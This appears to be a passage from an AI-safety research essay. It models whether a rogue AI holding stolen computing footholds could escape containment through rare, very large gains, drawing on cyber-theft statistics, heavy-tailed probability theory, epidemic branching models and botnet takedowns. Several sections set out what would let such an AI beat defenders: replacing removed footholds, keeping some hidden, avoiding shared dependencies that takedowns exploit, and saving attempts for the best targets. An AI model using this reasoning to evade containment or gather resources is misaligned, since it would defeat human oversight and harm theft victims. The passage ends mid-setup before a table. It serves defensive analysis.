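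Selection could make the tail look heavier than it is. The database that Malavasi and colleagues used has more than 132,000 incidents, but fewer than 3% had a known financial loss and the other details they needed. Large losses are more likely to become public, through lawsuits or company accounts. If the chance that a loss of size y enters the data grows as y^s, a true exponent of a will appear as a − s. For example, if that chance doubles with every tenfold increase in size, s is about 0.3, and a true exponent of 1.04 would look like 0.74.

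This matters less for cryptocurrency, because anyone can see a large theft on the blockchain. In a power law with exponent a, the largest of n events is typically around (n/2)^(1/a) times the median. TRM Labs' figures cover 207 hacks, the largest about 1,300 times the median, so a is roughly 0.64. This estimate relies on one six-month period and assumes the power law holds down to the median, but it is close to Maillart and Sornette's figure for records.

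### Catastrophes that hit many organisations at once

Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, compiled a list of 24 cyber catastrophes over about 30 years, each with economic losses of at least $800 million. Only six happened in the last decade, too few to fit a curve. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the sample by adding smaller events of the same kind.

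Henderson and colleagues used a language model to search cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit at least two organisations. It found more than 150 such events, which accounted for over 5,000 claims. Four were on Johansmeyer's list: MOVEit, the CrowdStrike outage, and the attacks on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, and CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers. A manual check of 600 claims found four errors. Insurance payouts are a poor measure of total losses because policies have upper limits. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed claims, adjusted for how many claims their data included from each year.

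They found a density exponent of 1.74. The density describes how common events of exactly a given size are, and its exponent is always one higher than the tail exponent, which is therefore 0.74. An event ten times larger is 5.5 times rarer. (The paper prints this calculation as 10^(−1.74), which would be 0.018. The correct power is 10^(−0.74), which gives the 0.18 they go on to use.)

To estimate how often larger events would happen, they drew 10,000 random resamples of their data and fitted a power law to each. The table shows the average time between events at least as large as a given multiple of MOVEit, the largest event in their data. It also shows the standard deviation, which measures how much the estimates varied across resamples.

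| Size compared with MOVEit | Average years between events | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | 206 | 621 |
| 250 | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 | 906 | 4,486 |

The spreads are so large that the last three rows show little more than that such events are rare. The averages are probably also too long, because a few resamples with light tails give waits of thousands of years. With a fixed exponent of 0.74, an event 100 times as large as MOVEit would happen about every 127 years instead of every 206.

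Past losses suggest even shorter waits for the second row. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, Johansmeyer's list has nine events at least ten times as large since 1998, or one every three years. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, when worms spread across a poorly defended internet. Only one event since 2005 has been ten times as large as the CrowdStrike outage, which cost $1.7 billion. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether one thinks the conditions of those early years could return.

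A lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff both fitted the data slightly better than the pure power law, but not by enough to decide between them. The paper uses the pure power law to estimate a worst case. If one of the other curves is right, the largest events are rarer than the table suggests.

### What does an exponent below 1 mean?

When the tail exponent is below 1, the average event size never settles at a fixed value. It keeps jumping upwards as more data comes in, because every so often a new event is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

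Nobody can steal more than the victim has, so thefts are capped and the average is finite, but it depends on the cap. With an exponent of 0.74, raising the cap tenfold makes the average 1.8 times as large. The amount the richest victim holds therefore affects the average theft, even if thieves almost never succeed in stealing it.

An exponent below 1 also determines how much of the total comes from the largest event. On average, all the smaller events together add up to a/(1 − a) times the largest. Adding the largest itself gives

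expected total ÷ largest event = 1/(1 − a)

The ratio of the total stolen to the largest theft is about 3.8 for an exponent of 0.74 and 2 for an exponent of 0.5. For a thousand thefts of equal size, it would be 1,000.

The counts for the first half of 2026 gave ratios of 3.3 to 4.5, close to 3.8. The ratio for 2025 was lower, about 2.3, or 1.8 without thefts from personal wallets. The ratio for all of 2026 will be lower still. TRM Labs' first-half total, the higher third-quarter count and the Binance theft add up to about $8.6 billion, only 1.4 times the Binance theft alone.

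These low ratios do not show that the exponent has fallen, because even with an exponent of 0.74, roughly one year in three should have a ratio of 2.3 or less, and one in seven should have 1.4 or less. The Binance theft was 4.2 times as large as the Bybit theft, the previous record. Given that it broke the record, its size was not very surprising, since with this exponent about a third of record-breaking thefts are at least 4.2 times as large as the record they break.

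### Losses are not gains

Most of these studies measure what victims lost, which can be far more than the attacker gained, as with NotPetya. Of the four catastrophes in Henderson and colleagues' data, the CrowdStrike outage was an accident. In the other three, Change Healthcare's owner paid a $22 million ransom, CDK Global reportedly paid about $25 million, and Clop may have made up to $100 million from MOVEit. Together, the attackers earned perhaps $150 million, less than 5% of the $3.2 billion or more that victims lost.

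The number of victims is also a poor measure of gain. A stolen customer record is worth little to most thieves, and a hundred million records are worth less than a hundred million times as much. The tail exponent for usable gains could therefore be quite different from the exponent for records or losses. Only the cryptocurrency figures come close to measuring gains, and they count the amount stolen before any of it is frozen or laundered.

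### The attempts nobody counts

All of these figures also leave out failed attempts. If one in ten attempts succeeds and one in a hundred successful thefts is huge, then one in a thousand attempts yields a huge gain. The number of failed attempts is unknown, but some partial substitutes exist.

Attackers never use most recorded flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck finds attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which would be about 1,400 in 2026. If an event the size of MOVEit happens about every four years, then at 2026's rate about one exploited flaw in 6,000 leads to such an event. Less than half as many flaws were recorded in 2025, so at that year's rate the figure would be about one in 3,000.

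This is a poor guide to an attacker's chances, because exploiting a flaw can mean anything from one break-in to thousands. It would also leave out the largest thefts. The thieves who robbed Bybit and Binance got in by tricking an employee, which no list of flaws includes.

Data breaches provide another denominator. *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, counts 1,803 data compromises in the United States in the first half of 2026. The full-year record is 3,321. At the first-half pace, an event the size of MOVEit would come about once in 14,000 compromises.

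For cryptocurrency, The Block reports that researchers on Immunefi's platform found 837 valid flaws in the first half of 2026, before attackers could use them. In the same months, attackers carried out 125 thefts by exploiting flaws in blockchain programs, according to TRM Labs. Simply adding the two counts suggests that attackers found the flaw first in about 13% of cases. Many of the 837 flaws were probably minor, though, since Immunefi paid an average of about $16,000 for each, far less than the $219,000 that a typical hack takes.

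Successful thefts can also go unnoticed. In August 2025 the analysis company Arkham reported that someone had taken 127,426 bitcoin, then worth about $3.5 billion, from the Chinese mining pool LuBian in December 2020. Neither LuBian nor the thief had announced it. If Arkham is right, this theft was larger than Bybit's and was missing from the statistics for nearly five years.

### Do the largest gains go only to states?

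Sypalo and Syrotin attribute only four of the 224 incidents in the first half of 2026 to North Korea, but 45% of the losses. The average North Korean theft took $150 million, compared with $3.3 million for everyone else. Chainalysis similarly found that North Korean thefts from 2022 to 2025 were concentrated in the highest value ranges. Its analyst Andrew Fierman said the country focused on large, centralised targets with big reserves in 2025, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025).

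The distribution of theft sizes is still heavy-tailed when North Korea's thefts are excluded. This matters because the statistics would be little evidence of what a small actor can do if large thefts needed a state's resources. Other thieves took about $720 million in the first half of 2026, including about $280 million from the Trezor wallet. The ratio of the total to the largest theft is 2.6, so these thefts are even more concentrated than the full set. The thief who emptied that wallet had to deceive its owner, which may not have taken many people. Nobody has publicly identified the thief, so we can't tell how much money or help they had.

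### Attackers who began with little

Cases in which the attackers are known show that people with few resources can reach a great deal.

In 2016 three men in their early twenties or younger created Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected cameras and home routers by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. The creators used the devices to knock websites offline. Two of them also used a related network of devices to make about $180,000 from fake clicks on advertisements.

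Mirai grew by very fast compounding, because every infected device searched for others to infect. At first the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes. Defenders could have seen it grow, but they would have had hours rather than months to respond.

Lapsus$ was a loose group of mostly teenagers that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung in 2021 and 2022. Its members bought stolen passwords, bribed employees and took over people's phone numbers. They also got into the computer of a support worker for Okta, a company that manages logins for thousands of organisations. Okta first said this could have affected up to 366 customers. It later found that the intruders had controlled the computer for 25 minutes and looked at the accounts of two customers, about 0.5% of the 366.

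In December 2024 Matthew Lane, a 19-year-old student in Massachusetts, used a stolen password to enter the systems of PowerSchool, which keeps records for schools across North America. The data covered more than 60 million students and about 10 million teachers. PowerSchool received a demand for about $2.85 million and paid a ransom. If Lane had spent $10,000 (an invented figure) and received the full amount, the leverage ratio before his arrest would have been 285. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay about $14 million.

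Each of these attackers gained access to far more than they could turn into money. The main exceptions are cryptocurrency thefts. Ilya Lichtenstein, who later admitted that he hacked Bitfinex, had no state backing, and the Poly Network thief appears to have acted alone. But neither kept most of what they took. These cases suggest that a skilled individual can break in but will find it harder to keep the money.

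These cases are a biased sample. The public knows who these attackers were because the police caught most of them, so the sample leaves out careful attackers, as well as the many teenagers who tried something similar and failed. These attackers also already had skill, a resource that their bank balances did not reflect.

### An estimate

Whether a gain is a resource jump depends on how much the actor already has. A gain of $219,000 is small for North Korea's hackers, but for someone with $10,000 it is about 22 times their money, or more than four doublings. Half of all recorded hacks bring in at least that much. Jumps that would matter to a very small actor therefore happen somewhere in the world about every other day.

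Much larger thefts are rarer. At least six thefts of more than $250 million took place between January 2025 and early December 2026: Bybit, the Trezor wallet, Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and Binance. North Korea carried out four of these, and Bitget's chief executive suspects it of the Bitget theft too (Grigera Naón, 2026, *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*). The estimated rate of thefts above $1 billion depends on the period used, because there were two in the last two years but only three since 2016, even counting LuBian.

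| Amount taken in one theft | Best estimate, worldwide | 95% range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Over $219,000 | About 200 a year | Roughly 180 to 240 a year |
| Over $250 million | About 3 a year | 1 to 7 a year |
| Over $1 billion, counting from 2016 | One every 4 years | One every 18 years to 0.8 a year |
| Over $1 billion, counting from 2025 | 1 a year | One every 8 years to 4 a year |

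The ranges hold only if thefts happen independently and at a constant rate, and both assumptions are doubtful. One group carried out most of the large thefts, and Chainalysis thinks the group slows down after a big theft to launder the money. The rate may also be rising, since TRM Labs' count of all hacks more than doubled in a year.

Two of the 207 hacks that TRM Labs recorded were thefts of more than $250 million. That is about 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 3.4%. The share of attempts must be lower. It would be 0.1% with ten attempts for every success, and 0.01% with a hundred.

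The rates in the table are for all the world's attackers combined. If ten groups were equally likely to pull off a $250 million theft, each would succeed about once every three years on average, and with a thousand such groups the average would be over three hundred years. North Korea has managed about two a year, far more than either figure, but it has large teams that do this full time. The Trezor theft is the only recent one that a small actor without state backing may have carried out, so the rate for all such actors combined could be anywhere from one every few decades to about three a year.

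## What happens to a growth-rate model of containment when jumps are added?

In the plain growth model, defenders win if they remove resources faster than the hostile actor gains them. If the actor can also make jumps, it has some chance each year of reaching the threshold, even while its resources are shrinking. A simple model can illustrate what that chance depends on, though most of its numbers are invented.

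### Adding jumps to the equation

Without jumps, a foothold worth $10,000, with g at 0.5 a year and c at 1, shrinks to about $6,100 after one year and $70 after ten. It never reaches a threshold K of $1 billion, however long defenders leave it alone.

Now suppose that the actor also succeeds in λ compromises a year, each with a random usable gain of at least y₀, and that

P(gain greater than y) = (y/y₀)^(−a)

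What the actor already holds is tiny compared with K, so to cross K in one step it needs a single gain of about K. Such gains come at a yearly rate of

λ(K/y₀)^(−a)

When this crossing rate is small, it roughly equals the chance of crossing within a year. Neither g nor c appears in the rate, so doubling c does not change that chance as long as the foothold exists and the actor keeps trying.

Suppose λ is 10 and the smallest gain, y₀, is $100,000, which makes K 10,000 times y₀. If the tail exponent is 0.74, the estimate from insurance claims, about one gain in 900 exceeds K, and the chance of crossing is 1.1% a year. If the exponent is 1.5, one gain in a million exceeds K, and the chance is 0.001% a year.

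| Tail exponent | K = $100 million | K = $1 billion | K = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% a year | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.74 | 5.8% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1.24 | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0.00003% |

The first three exponents are close to published estimates for different kinds of cyber loss. At a threshold of $1 billion, their results differ by a factor of almost 900. The last column also applies if K is $1 billion but defenders take back 90% of every gain, because the actor must then take $10 billion to keep $1 billion.

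Ten successes a year is a generous assumption. At that rate, one foothold would account for between five and six thefts of more than $219,000 a year, so 36 footholds would match the roughly 200 recorded worldwide. If a foothold succeeded only once every ten years, the annual chance at an exponent of 0.74 would fall from 1.1% to 0.011%.

### Removing footholds and replacing them

A hundred independent footholds have a combined crossing rate of 1.1 a year at an exponent of 0.74, so the chance that at least one crosses K within a year is 1 − e^(−1.1), or 67%. They would also carry out nearly three times as many large thefts as the world now records, so this scenario is much worse than the present.

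Removal lowers the risk by shortening the time a foothold has for its attempts. If defenders end each foothold at an average rate of r a year, the chance that it crosses K first is

crossing rate/(crossing rate + r)

At a removal rate of four a year, a foothold lasts three months on average and has a 0.27% chance of crossing before it is removed. The chance is 0.06% if the median lifetime matches Mandiant's 14-day detection figure, and 0.5% if it matches the 122-day figure for espionage.

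If the actor doesn't replace any of the hundred footholds, the chance that any of them ever crosses K is 24%. But if the actor replaces each one as soon as it is lost, it starts 400 new footholds a year, each with a 0.27% chance of crossing K, and the yearly risk is back at 67%. Faster removal then makes no difference, because the actor is always making attempts from a hundred footholds.

The useful quantity is therefore foothold-years, the number of footholds multiplied by how long each one lasts. An actor that starts 100 footholds a year and loses each after three months has about 25 at any time and a 24% chance of crossing K each year. If defenders remove them twice as fast, the risk falls to 13%. If the actor responds by starting 200 a year, the risk returns to 24%.

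Footholds that defenders never find can matter more than the rest. Suppose that 10 of the original 100 stay hidden and the actor replaces none of the others. The 90 that defenders remove have a combined 22% chance of ever crossing K, while the 10 hidden ones have a combined 10% chance every year. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says that one surefire way to neutralise an AI that may have survived a clean-up is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely, but calls this extremely costly.

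### The principle of a single big jump

The crossing rate ignores the possibility that several medium-sized gains could add up to K. For heavy-tailed gains, this is a good approximation. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, explain that when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is unusually large, the reason is nearly always one very large term. For N independent gains and a high level X,

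P(sum greater than X) ≈ P(largest greater than X) ≈ N × P(one gain greater than X)

This holds for power laws with any exponent above zero. Sums of ordinary quantities behave differently. If a hundred people weigh far more in total than expected, many of them are probably somewhat heavy.

Foss, Konstantopoulos and Zachary (2005), in *The principle of a single big jump*, study what happens when something also pulls the total down. They begin with a classical theorem about a running total that falls by an average of d per step, and the chance that it ever rises above a high level y. After n steps the total has typically fallen by nd, so a single jump has to be larger than y + nd. Adding up the chances over all n gives

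P(total ever exceeds y) ≈ (1/d) × ∫ P(gain greater than z) dz, from z = y to infinity

The chance that the total ever exceeds a given high level is proportional to 1/d, where d is the net loss rate, so doubling d halves the chance. Suppose the exponent is 1.5. The average gain is then $300,000, and ten gains a year bring in $3 million. If defenders remove $5 million a year, the net loss is $2 million a year and the chance that the total ever exceeds $1 billion is about 1%. If they remove $7 million, the net loss doubles to $4 million and the chance falls to about 0.5%. If the gains had the same average but followed an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, removing $5 million a year would make the chance less than 1 in 10^500.

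The theorem requires independent steps, a finite average gain, a total that falls on average, and a heavy enough tail, which ordinary power laws and lognormal distributions have. Foss and colleagues extend it to steps whose distribution varies with background conditions, such as defenders alternating between high and low alert. The result still holds if the total falls on average over a whole cycle and very long cycles are rare enough.

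With an exponent of 0.74, the average gain is infinite, which violates one of these conditions. *Tail Asymptotics for the Supremum of a Random Walk* (Denisov, Foss and Korshunov, 2013) covers this case. If the average gain is infinite and the average loss is finite, the total eventually passes every level, so no fixed removal budget is enough. Even if the largest target holds only $10 billion, capping the gains, the average gain is $7.4 million, and defenders would have to remove $74 million a year from this one foothold to keep up.

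Defenders in the growth model remove a share of what the actor has, which works better than removing a fixed amount because the pull gets stronger as x rises. *Metastable Behaviour of Small Noise Lévy-Driven Diffusions* (Imkeller and Pavlyukevich, 2018) analyses this kind of system, which is like a ball in a well pushed around by random shocks. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the ball gets out only through an unlikely run of pushes in the same direction, and the average wait grows exponentially with the depth of the well. With power-law shocks, the wait depends on the distance to the edge of the well, not its depth.

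In the containment model, the distance to the edge is K, and the depth of the well is proportional to c − g. Doubling c − g would double the logarithm of the wait if shocks follow a bell curve, which could turn a thousand years into a million, but would barely change the wait if they follow a power law. These results hold in the limit where shocks are small compared with the well, so they fit best when K is far above the actor's usual gains.

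Power-law shocks also give less warning. *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) describes the system as leaving in one big jump, without first climbing the barrier.

### What if no single target holds enough?

If every compromise brings in less than K, the actor cannot cross in one step. It needs several large gains and has to keep the earlier ones until the last arrives. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) works out the waiting time when every jump has a maximum size b. In the simplest case, crossing a distance K takes K/b jumps, rounded up. As b falls, the typical waiting time rises sharply each time the actor needs one more jump.

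The table applies this to the example with λ = 10 and an exponent of 0.74. It assumes that defenders take back large gains after three months on average.

| Most that one compromise can bring in | Large gains needed | Smallest gain that can be one of them | Yearly chance of reaching $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | $1 billion | 1.1% |
| $900 million | 2 | $100 million | At most about 0.09% |
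| $600 million | 2 | $400 million | At most about 0.01% |
| $400 million | 3 | $200 million | At most about 0.0003% |

Even a limit just below K reduces the risk more than tenfold. It also makes the speed of recovery matter again, because without a limit the actor crosses K before defenders can take anything back. If defenders needed a year instead of three months to take back a large gain, the risk in the two middle rows would be up to four times as high. But nobody knows K, so a limit that looks safe may be too high.

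### When rare jumps set the speed of spread

So far g has been below c. If g is above c, the actor will reach K by growth alone, but jumps may get it there much sooner. Biologists have studied a similar problem.

Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, model a beneficial mutation spreading across a landscape. If offspring settle nearby, the edge of the mutants' region advances at a constant speed proportional to the square root of their growth advantage. But occasionally one lands far away and founds a new colony, which grows and produces offspring that also settle far away.

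The outcome depends on how quickly jumps become rarer with distance. Suppose that, in two dimensions, the rate of jumps to a particular spot at distance r falls as 1/r^(2+μ). If μ is above 3, long jumps are too rare to matter and the region's radius grows at a constant speed. If μ is between 2 and 3, the radius grows as t^(1/(μ−2)), so at μ = 2.5 it quadruples whenever the time doubles. If μ is below 2, the radius grows faster than any power of time but slower than exponentially.

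When μ is between 2 and 3, long-run growth hardly depends on how fast each colony grows, although this pattern takes longer to appear when colonies grow slowly. When μ is below 2, local growth still has some influence. Hallatschek and Fisher write that the jumps that matter are "very rare — but not too rare", roughly the least likely jumps that have happened by a given time.

They also show why smooth equations fail here. In reality, only whole mutants can arrive, but the equations let a tiny fraction of one arrive everywhere at once and start multiplying, so they predict exponential growth for every power law.

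A containment model that adds the average gain from jumps to g makes the same mistake. In the example with a $10 billion target, the average income from jumps is $74 million a year, but in a typical year the largest of the ten gains is only about $4 million. The smooth version would greatly overstate what the actor usually has and leave out the small chance of a billion-dollar gain.

The analogy has limits. A jump in the biological model moves one mutant to a new place, and everything else comes from local growth. This is closer to a worm that steals one password and then spreads through a new group of machines than to the Bybit theft. The mutants also never lose ground, whereas defenders can remove a new foothold before it grows.

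Early data can mislead in both settings. Long jumps start to matter only once there has been time for some of them to be about as long as the region is wide. Until then the spread looks steady, and someone who measured it would conclude that local growth fully explains it.

### Most footholds die out and a few explode

Jumps also make the actor's fate less certain when the average outcome stays the same. Suppose each foothold creates R new ones on average before defenders remove it. This is a branching process, which epidemiologists also use to model infections. Falcó and Corral (2022), in *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events*, point out that the average size of an outbreak depends only on R and the pace of infection, whether everyone infects about the same number of people or a few infect hundreds.

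The chance of survival does depend on it. If a few cases cause most infections, most outbreaks die out because they never include such a case. The survivors must then be larger, since the average over all outbreaks is unchanged:

average size of survivors = average size of all outbreaks/share that survive

Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Superspreaders and High Variance Infectious Diseases*, derive a simple approximation for the share that survive. If R is slightly above 1 and V is the variance in the number of new cases per case, an outbreak that starts from one case survives with probability

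2(R − 1)/(R² + V − R)

Let R be 1.1. If the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for independent random events, V is also 1.1 and about 17% of outbreaks survive. If V is 12.1, ten times R² and in line with their estimate for COVID-19, only 1.6% survive. Those survivors are on average about ten times as large as in the Poisson case.

The effect can be strong even when R is far above 1. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* calculates that a disease with an average of three new cases per case, and variation similar to that of the 2003 SARS virus, survives 24% of the time, compared with 94% under a Poisson distribution. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found the same "feast or famine" pattern in simulated households, where more variation in infectiousness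 made an outbreak more likely to stop at once, but also more likely to infect everyone if it did not.

This helps defenders who face one small foothold, but it makes their record hard to interpret. With R at 1.1 and V at 12.1, there is a 44% chance that 50 footholds will all die out, even though a surviving line would grow exponentially. Seeing all 50 die out is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

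A jump can also carry an actor past the early stage when it could easily die out. *Multi-scale modelling reveals that early super-spreader events are a likely contributor* simulated new virus variants and found that even highly infectious ones often died out if they began with a single person, but were unlikely to if they began with 100. One compromise that yields a hundred machines could likewise make a rogue AI unlikely to die out.

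Falcó and Corral's results assume a tail exponent between 1 and 2, so the average is finite but the variance is not. They do not apply directly to an exponent of 0.74 unless one adds a limit on the size of gains.

### Can an actor with few resources make large jumps?

In the simplest model, compromise attempts are as frequent, and their targets as valuable, from a foothold worth $70 as from one worth $10,000. That assumption is hard to believe if attempts require money or computing power.

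If the rate of successful compromises is instead proportional to x, it falls as the foothold shrinks. If it starts at λ a year, the total over the foothold's life is λ/(c − g), ignoring what smaller gains add to x. With λ at 10 and c − g at 1 a year, that is ten compromises and a 1.1% chance of ever crossing K. With c − g at 4, the chance is 0.27%. In this version, the total risk depends heavily on g and c, and it rises steeply as g approaches c.

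The recorded cases fall between the two versions. The attackers who backdoored XZ Utils and the student who broke into PowerSchool had few resources compared with what they reached, but a large state organisation carried out most of the biggest thefts. Which version fits an AI may depend on whether skill or computing power limits its attempts. A copy of a skilled model stays just as skilled when the actor's money runs out, as long as it has a machine to run on.

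An actor may also be too small to hold on to what it takes, like a thief with no way to launder stolen money. Ecologists describe a similar limit, the Allee threshold, which is the density below which a population shrinks because its members depend on one another. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (Korolev, 2015) shows that when this threshold is high enough, individuals that travel far ahead of the others are at a disadvantage, because too few others are there to sustain growth.

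Korolev suggests that raising the threshold could work better than trying to kill an invader. Programmes against the European gypsy moth already do this with artificial pheromones, which stop males from finding the few females in a sparse population. Identity checks on cloud accounts might similarly raise the threshold for small footholds. But these measures work best against small, scattered gains, and a large enough jump takes the actor over the threshold in one step.

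### Attempts are not independent

Every attempt may also expose the actor. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of a huge gain and a 5% chance of discovery, the actor can expect to make about 20 attempts before defenders find it. Its chance of a huge gain is then about 2%, no matter how quickly it works.

An actor that knows this will save its attempts for the best targets, as the Bybit thieves apparently did. Its gains are then no longer random draws from the worldwide distribution. A patient actor may make fewer attempts but gain more from each success, so the model could be wrong in either direction.

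Attempts can also warn other potential victims, which lowers the success rate for every attacker. But warnings do not always help. After the theft from Bitget, thieves still used the same method on Binance.

Footholds that share a weakness or a method may succeed or fail together. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) shows that the principle of a single big jump still holds if no likely state of the shared factor makes huge gains much more common than usual. When the dependence is too strong, the principle fails because a large total can come from many large gains at once, most obviously when all the gains are identical.

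The risk from the hundred footholds depends heavily on how much they have in common. If they are independent, the risk at an exponent of 0.74 is 67% a year. If they all attack the same target in the same way, only one gain is available and the risk is back to 1.1%. If they share a method but use it on a hundred different victims of similar size, each gain needs to be only $10 million for the total to reach $1 billion, and the risk is 28%. A $900 million limit on each target would not help in that case, because no single gain needs to be close to that large.

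### Defenders make jumps too

Criminals often control hijacked computers through a few servers, so defenders who get into those servers can reach them all. The best-known example is Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver ransomware and other malware. The FBI began investigating Emotet in 2017, after it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for weeks. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) reports that Emotet included 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, about 45,000 of them in the United States.

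In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). They had gained access to a server that distributed the malware's updates. ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* explains that police replaced the malware on that server with files that stopped infected computers from communicating with the network. Police could therefore use the criminals' own update channel to disable machines they could not have visited one by one.

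WannaCry is an even more lopsided case. In May 2017 this worm spread to more than 200,000 computers and encrypted their files. On each computer, the worm first checked whether a certain web address existed, and stopped if it did. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address for about $10 to study the worm and accidentally halted most of its spread. Files it had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

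Takedowns like Emotet's have continued. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes an operation against a network that had infected more than 700,000 computers. The authorities deleted the malware from victims' machines and seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*, reported that the United States, Germany and Canada acted in March 2026 against four networks totaling more than three million devices, mostly devices such as webcams and Wi-Fi routers.

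In the model, a takedown removes all the footholds that depend on the same server. Whether it comes soon enough depends on the combined crossing rate, which was 1.1 a year for a hundred footholds. If a takedown takes three years on average, roughly the time between the FBI's first Emotet case and the operation, the chance that one of the footholds crosses K first is 77%. If it takes three months, the chance is 22%.

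Takedowns are also often temporary. Lyngaas noted in CyberScoop that TrickBot, another large network, had survived disruption by Microsoft and US Cyber Command. A former Dutch investigator told him that success often depends on arresting the main people and holding them for some time. Emotet returned in November 2021, about ten months after its takedown. Like the removal of a single foothold, a takedown delays the actor only briefly if the actor can quickly reverse it.

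Defenders may find it harder to repeat this against a rogue AI. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy carried its own model and control software, so no single server directed them all. Defenders would also have nobody to arrest. But the copies might still share something defenders could attack, such as a payment account or a weakness in the model. A rogue AI that avoided every shared dependency would find it harder to coordinate its copies and pool its gains.

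### When is the growth-rate model good enough?

The plain model works well for an actor that grows fast. Growing from $10,000 to $1 billion takes a little under 17 doublings, so an actor that doubles every month needs about 17 months. In that time, a single foothold has only a 1.5% chance of crossing K by a jump, even with λ at 10 and an exponent of 0.74, so defenders should worry mainly about growth. If the actor doubles once a year, the chance of crossing K by a jump during the 17 years is about 17%, which is too large to ignore. If its resources are shrinking, all of the risk comes from jumps.

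The plain model is also adequate if every target within the actor's reach holds far less than K, defenders take back gains quickly, and the actor cannot rob many targets at once. It works too if the actor's success is proportional to its resources and its gains are modest, because jumps then act much like ordinary growth.

Otherwise defenders learn little from x and need to watch other quantities. The largest usable gain from any one compromise determines whether a one-step crossing is possible. Foothold-years, including an allowance for undiscovered footholds, determine how many chances the actor gets. The time it takes to freeze or recover a large gain matters whenever the actor needs more than one such gain.

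The rate of huge gains is the hardest to measure, since a defender may never have seen one, but the defender can estimate it indirectly from medium-sized gains. With an exponent of 0.74, gains above $10 million are about 30 times as common as gains above $1 billion, so ten a year above $10 million would suggest one above $1 billion every three years. With an exponent of 1, the estimate would be one every ten years. The tail remains uncertain even with these counts, but a sudden rise in medium-sized gains would be a warning that x alone does not give.

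## Does holding most of the resources protect against an opponent that can jump?

A hostile AI on a few stolen machines would have nearly everyone else against it. If people and the AI systems on their side hold almost all of the world's resources, they can use whatever methods the hostile AI uses, on a much larger scale. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known version of this argument.

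Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He assumes that for every strategy the AI could use to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that works about as well. He calls this the "strategy-stealing" assumption, after a term from game theory. For example, an AI that wants money for paperclips and an AI that wants money for its owners can run the same business. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, the AI should end up with 1% of the influence on average.

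The argument rests on a theorem by Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a fixed total among the players without favouring anyone. If a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can get at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, given what the others do. With k = 100, that fraction is 99%.

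To prove this, Taylor splits the majority into 99 teams, each as large as the minority. Each team chooses its actions by the same random procedure as the minority. All hundred teams are then in the same position, so each can expect 1%.

The majority has to know enough about the minority's strategy to copy it, which Taylor considers a major problem. In the real world, the best action also depends on the actor's circumstances, so someone who lacks a particular stolen password cannot copy a plan that relies on it.

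### The 2% bound

An average of 1% could mean that the AI always ends up with 1%, or that it has a 1% chance of getting everything. For containment, the important number is the chance that the AI ever becomes unstoppable. Suppose for now that this takes half of all resources.

If neither side has an edge, the AI's share is a fair game: its expected future value always equals its present value. Let p be the chance that the share ever reaches 50%, and suppose that the AI stops playing if it gets there. It then has at least 50% with probability p, and at worst nothing otherwise, so its average share is at least p × 50%. But the average must still be 1%, so

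p ≤ 0.01/0.5 = 2%

A gambler who enters a fair casino with $1 has the same limit: at most a 2% chance of ever having $50, whatever the size of the bets. A jump that goes past the target lowers the chance. If the AI can win only by going straight from 1% of the resources to 100%, its chance is at most 1%.

Jumps change how long the contest takes. Suppose the AI's share rises or falls by one percentage point each week with equal probability. If the share reaches 50%, getting there takes about 16 years on average, and people can watch it pass through every value on the way. If the AI stakes everything on one attempt with a 2% chance of success, the contest could end in a week. Its chance of winning is 2% in both cases.

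The comparison changes when one side has an edge. The table shows the AI's chance of going from 1% to 50% of the resources in one-point steps, and in a single all-or-nothing jump with the same average return on its stake.

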